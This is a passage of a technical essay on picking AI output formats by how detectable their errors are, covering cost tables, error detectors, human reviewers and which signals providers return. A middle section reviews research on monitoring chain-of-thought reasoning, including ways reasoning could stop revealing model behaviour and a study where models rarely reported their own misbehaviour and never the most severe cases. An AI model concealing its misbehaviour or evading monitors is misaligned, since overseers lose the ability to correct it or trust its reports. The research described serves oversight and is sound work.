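| 30 reviews | 720 | 700 | 500 |
| 100 reviews | 900 | 1,000 (review everything) | 830 |

Direct answers with a detector become preferable to reasoning without one when a missed error is worse than having to do about 31 reviews. This comparison matters in practice because some commercial models don't return token probabilities when they reason.

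If the developer can also run a detector on the reasoned answers, reasoning has the lowest cost in every row, even though its errors are harder to detect. The result in the last row could reverse, because the margin of error for the AUROC after reasoning (0.774) includes 0.67. At 0.67, the cost of reasoning would rise from 830 to 970, above the 900 for direct answers. However, the 900 assumes a detector that catches 99% of errors, which no real detector is likely to do because models repeat some errors with full confidence.

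When two formats are equally accurate, the one whose errors are easier to detect is clearly better. For example, prompting Llama to break CommonsenseQA questions into smaller problems lowered the AUROC for error detection but hardly changed accuracy. Direct answers are therefore better in that case, no matter how serious a missed error would be.

### Reasons to count detectability

Higher stakes make a detectable format more attractive, but only up to a point. If the stakes are high enough, it is cheapest to review every answer, and then detectability has no value. Without a detector, this happens when a missed error costs more than about 11 reviews for direct answers and 43 for reasoned ones. With a detector, the saving from asking for reasoning instead of direct answers shrinks from 55% to 8% as the cost of a missed error rises from 10 to 100 times the cost of a review. A detector helps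 most when people can check some answers but not all.

Human review also makes an alarm more useful, because without a reviewer the system can only withhold the flagged answer. How much it helps depends on how many answers people can review. If they can check 50 of every 1,000, about 65 errors would still get through with direct answers, under the same assumptions. With reasoning, 23 would get through without any review, and 17 with the same 50 reviews.

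A third reason is that errors compound when a model works in several steps. Over five independent steps, a detector that catches 75% of the errors in direct answers raises the share of runs without an error from 61% to 89%, which matches the share for reasoning without a detector. But false alarms compound too, and about three runs in four would stop for at least one review.

### Reasons to leave the format alone

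Accuracy should usually come first, because a prevented error does no harm and needs no review. The ARC-Challenge figures support this, but many formats differ much less in accuracy than reasoning and direct answers do. For instance, when Cook and Song had models write labels freely or under a mask, accuracy was nearly the same. In such cases, the developer loses little accuracy by choosing the format whose errors are easier to detect.

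A developer could also keep the most accurate format and improve the detector. This is often better, particularly for answers that include reasoning, where agreement between complete samples remains a more reliable sign of errors than token probabilities. But generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and a better detector can't recover a signal that the format has removed.

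Often the recipient needs a particular format. A billing program, for example, can't use a paragraph. In that case the system can produce one text for checking and another for delivery, though this requires extra model runs and the two texts may disagree. If people merely prefer a format, the developer can estimate what that preference is worth and include the estimate in $K$.

The most serious objection is that a signal that works today may disappear with the next model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways written reasoning could stop revealing what a model is doing. Developers might train against a monitor that reads the reasoning, or accidentally let the reasoning affect the grades used in training. Models might also reason in internal states instead of text.

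Monitoring may still be possible when a model's reasoning is not readable text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared monitors for models that reason in text and in internal states. How well the monitors detected a model's reliance on a hint depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on the form of the reasoning. A developer who runs an open model may therefore be able to use its internals when readable text is lost. A developer who uses a model through an API has fewer options, which is a good reason to prefer detectors that need only text.

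### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Researchers who look for misbehaviour in written reasoning face a similar trade-off. They call reasoning monitorable if an observer can use it to tell what the model is doing. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) call the price of keeping it that way a "monitorability tax". They also introduced a score that later studies have adopted:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}$$

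Sensitivity is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.72, the product of the two. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25 on average.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used this score to track two small models during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and proper formatting. Monitorability typically rose quickly and then levelled off or fell slightly, while task performance kept improving in most runs. Monitorability and performance were only weakly related, so a more capable model may not have more revealing reasoning. The kind of training mattered more than capability. Adding a final stage of training on following instructions raised the peak score from 0.542 to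 0.639 for one model and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the other.

The score also varies with the behaviour being monitored. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares the company's open model Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths, because longer outputs are often easier to monitor. When the prompt said that an authority endorsed a planted answer, the monitor scored about 0.90 on Beam and 0.5 to 0.6 on GLM-5.3-Flash. The monitor scored low on both models when checking whether they had changed a moral judgement to agree with the user.

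The clearest estimate of the extra tokens needed comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter reasoning. A language model rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the average on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained GPT-OSS-120B again, rewarding reasoning that made its output more predictable.

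| Questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, giving up a fifth of the savings recovered more than half of the loss. The tradeoff was much worse in mathematics, where giving up more than a quarter of the savings recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

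These figures don't show what must be given up to detect factual errors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says the ultimate goal of such monitoring is to detect dangerous actions, and the tests on Beam look for cheating, deference and hidden abilities. Reasoning may show that a model copied a planted answer. But a model that has learned a wrong date can reason openly from it, and an observer who doesn't know the right date would see nothing unusual.

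The methods are more transferable than the numerical results. Error detection also requires comparisons at similar lengths and a count of false alarms. A developer who shortens the reasoning to save tokens should retest the detector.

Adding a field for the model to report its own faults is unlikely to be an easy substitute. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that an outside judge had flagged. They never reported the most severe cases, even when the instructions required them to use a tool. Factual errors might be different, since a model can't report an error that it has no sign of, but the weak results for stated confidence also suggest that self-reporting would work poorly.

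### People who review answers also miss errors

The cost formula assumes that reviewers correct every flagged error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice faults in written reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short scenario, a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its verdict. In some cases the researchers had removed a step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. The workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

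The last column treats the participants as a detector and converts their yes-or-no replies into an AUROC.

| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.62 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 0.77 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 0.75 |

People were about as good as a middling automatic detector at finding contradictions and fabrications, but much worse at finding missing steps. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common fault in the reasoning of six image models. Models that took the same test as the people were also weak at finding missing steps, so replacing a human reviewer with a model may not help.

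Confident phrases such as "without doubt" also cut the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39%, but hardly changed how much participants agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. If half of readers would notice an error in a neutrally worded explanation, about 38% would notice it in a confident one. A developer who asks for confident explanations may make human review less effective.

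If reviewers recognise only a share $h$ of the errors sent to them, the share of errors caught falls from $s$ to $sh$. With $h=0.69$, reviewing every direct answer on ARC-Challenge would still leave more errors than letting the model reason before answering, with no review. That value of $h$ is probably too pessimistic for a specialist who can look up the answer, because the participants were judging moral scenarios, where there is often nothing to look up, and the planted errors were in the reasoning, not necessarily in the verdict.

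Every participant saw some reasoning, so the study can't show whether people catch more wrong answers when they see it or when they don't. A developer could find out by showing half of the reviewers only the answer.

### Which signals the main providers return

A detector can also use only what the provider returns, which for the newest commercial models is often just text. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. They can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they have to choose between reasoning and token probabilities. This is the choice between the first two columns of the cost table.

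Anthropic's models offer fewer options for detecting errors. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers calls to Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the token probability setting as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. Each request returns one answer, and newer models reject any temperature below 1. A sampling-based detector still works, because a developer can send the same request several times and a temperature of 1 works well for sampling.

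Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives developers the full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the caller gets either a summary written by a different model or nothing. Several models, including Claude Fable 5.2, always have reasoning available and may refuse a request to put their internal reasoning in the answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 also provide only summaries. A detector that measures hedging or word choice in a summary partly measures the style of the model that wrote the summary.

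Reasoning length is one signal of error still available on Claude. Anthropic charges for the hidden reasoning tokens, so users can estimate the length from the bill. Length was a useful signal on one of Singal's question sets.

It is less clear whether Google's newest models return token probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* announced them for Gemini on its cloud platform, including the probabilities of the main alternative tokens. But in a forum post titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reports that those two models don't return them, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. One user's report doesn't establish Google's policy, so it is worth sending a test request before designing a detector that relies on these probabilities.

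Probes need activations, so in practice the developer has to run a model with open weights. Doing so also gives the developer the raw logits and the full reasoning, which the provider can't withdraw later. If the best open model is less accurate on the task, the developer can include that loss in the same cost formula.

### A procedure for choosing

1. **Estimate the cost of a missed error in reviews.** A rough figure such as 10 or 100 is enough. Also note how many answers people can actually review.
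2. **List the formats that the recipient can use.** For each one, send a test request to see which signals come back. If only one format is usable, skip to step 4 and consider checking a second text.
3. **Measure accuracy without a detector.** Give the same graded questions to every format and calculate $1-e_{\text{accurate}}/e_{\text{detectable}}$, the share of errors that the detector must catch to draw level. If no detector comes close at a tolerable number of reviews, choose the more accurate format. Rare errors require many questions: at an error rate of 2%, 500 questions yield about ten errors.
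4. **Test a simple detector on each remaining format.** Start with token probabilities if they are available, or with a few repeated samples if they aren't. Set the threshold on some questions and count missed errors and false alarms on others. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) asks whether reading a model's reasoning adds anything to watching its actions. The equivalent check here is whether a detector that reads the reasoning beats one that reads only the answer.
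5. **Test the reviewers.** Mix some answers with known errors into their queue, in the format they will see, and use the share they catch as $h$.
6. **Calculate the total cost of each design.** Include extra model runs, delays and any conversion between formats. Then double and halve the cost of a missed error. If the winner changes, the decision rests on that estimate, and it deserves more work than the detector does.
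7. **Keep the graded questions.** When the provider changes the model or stops returning a signal, run the comparison again before moving users to the new version.
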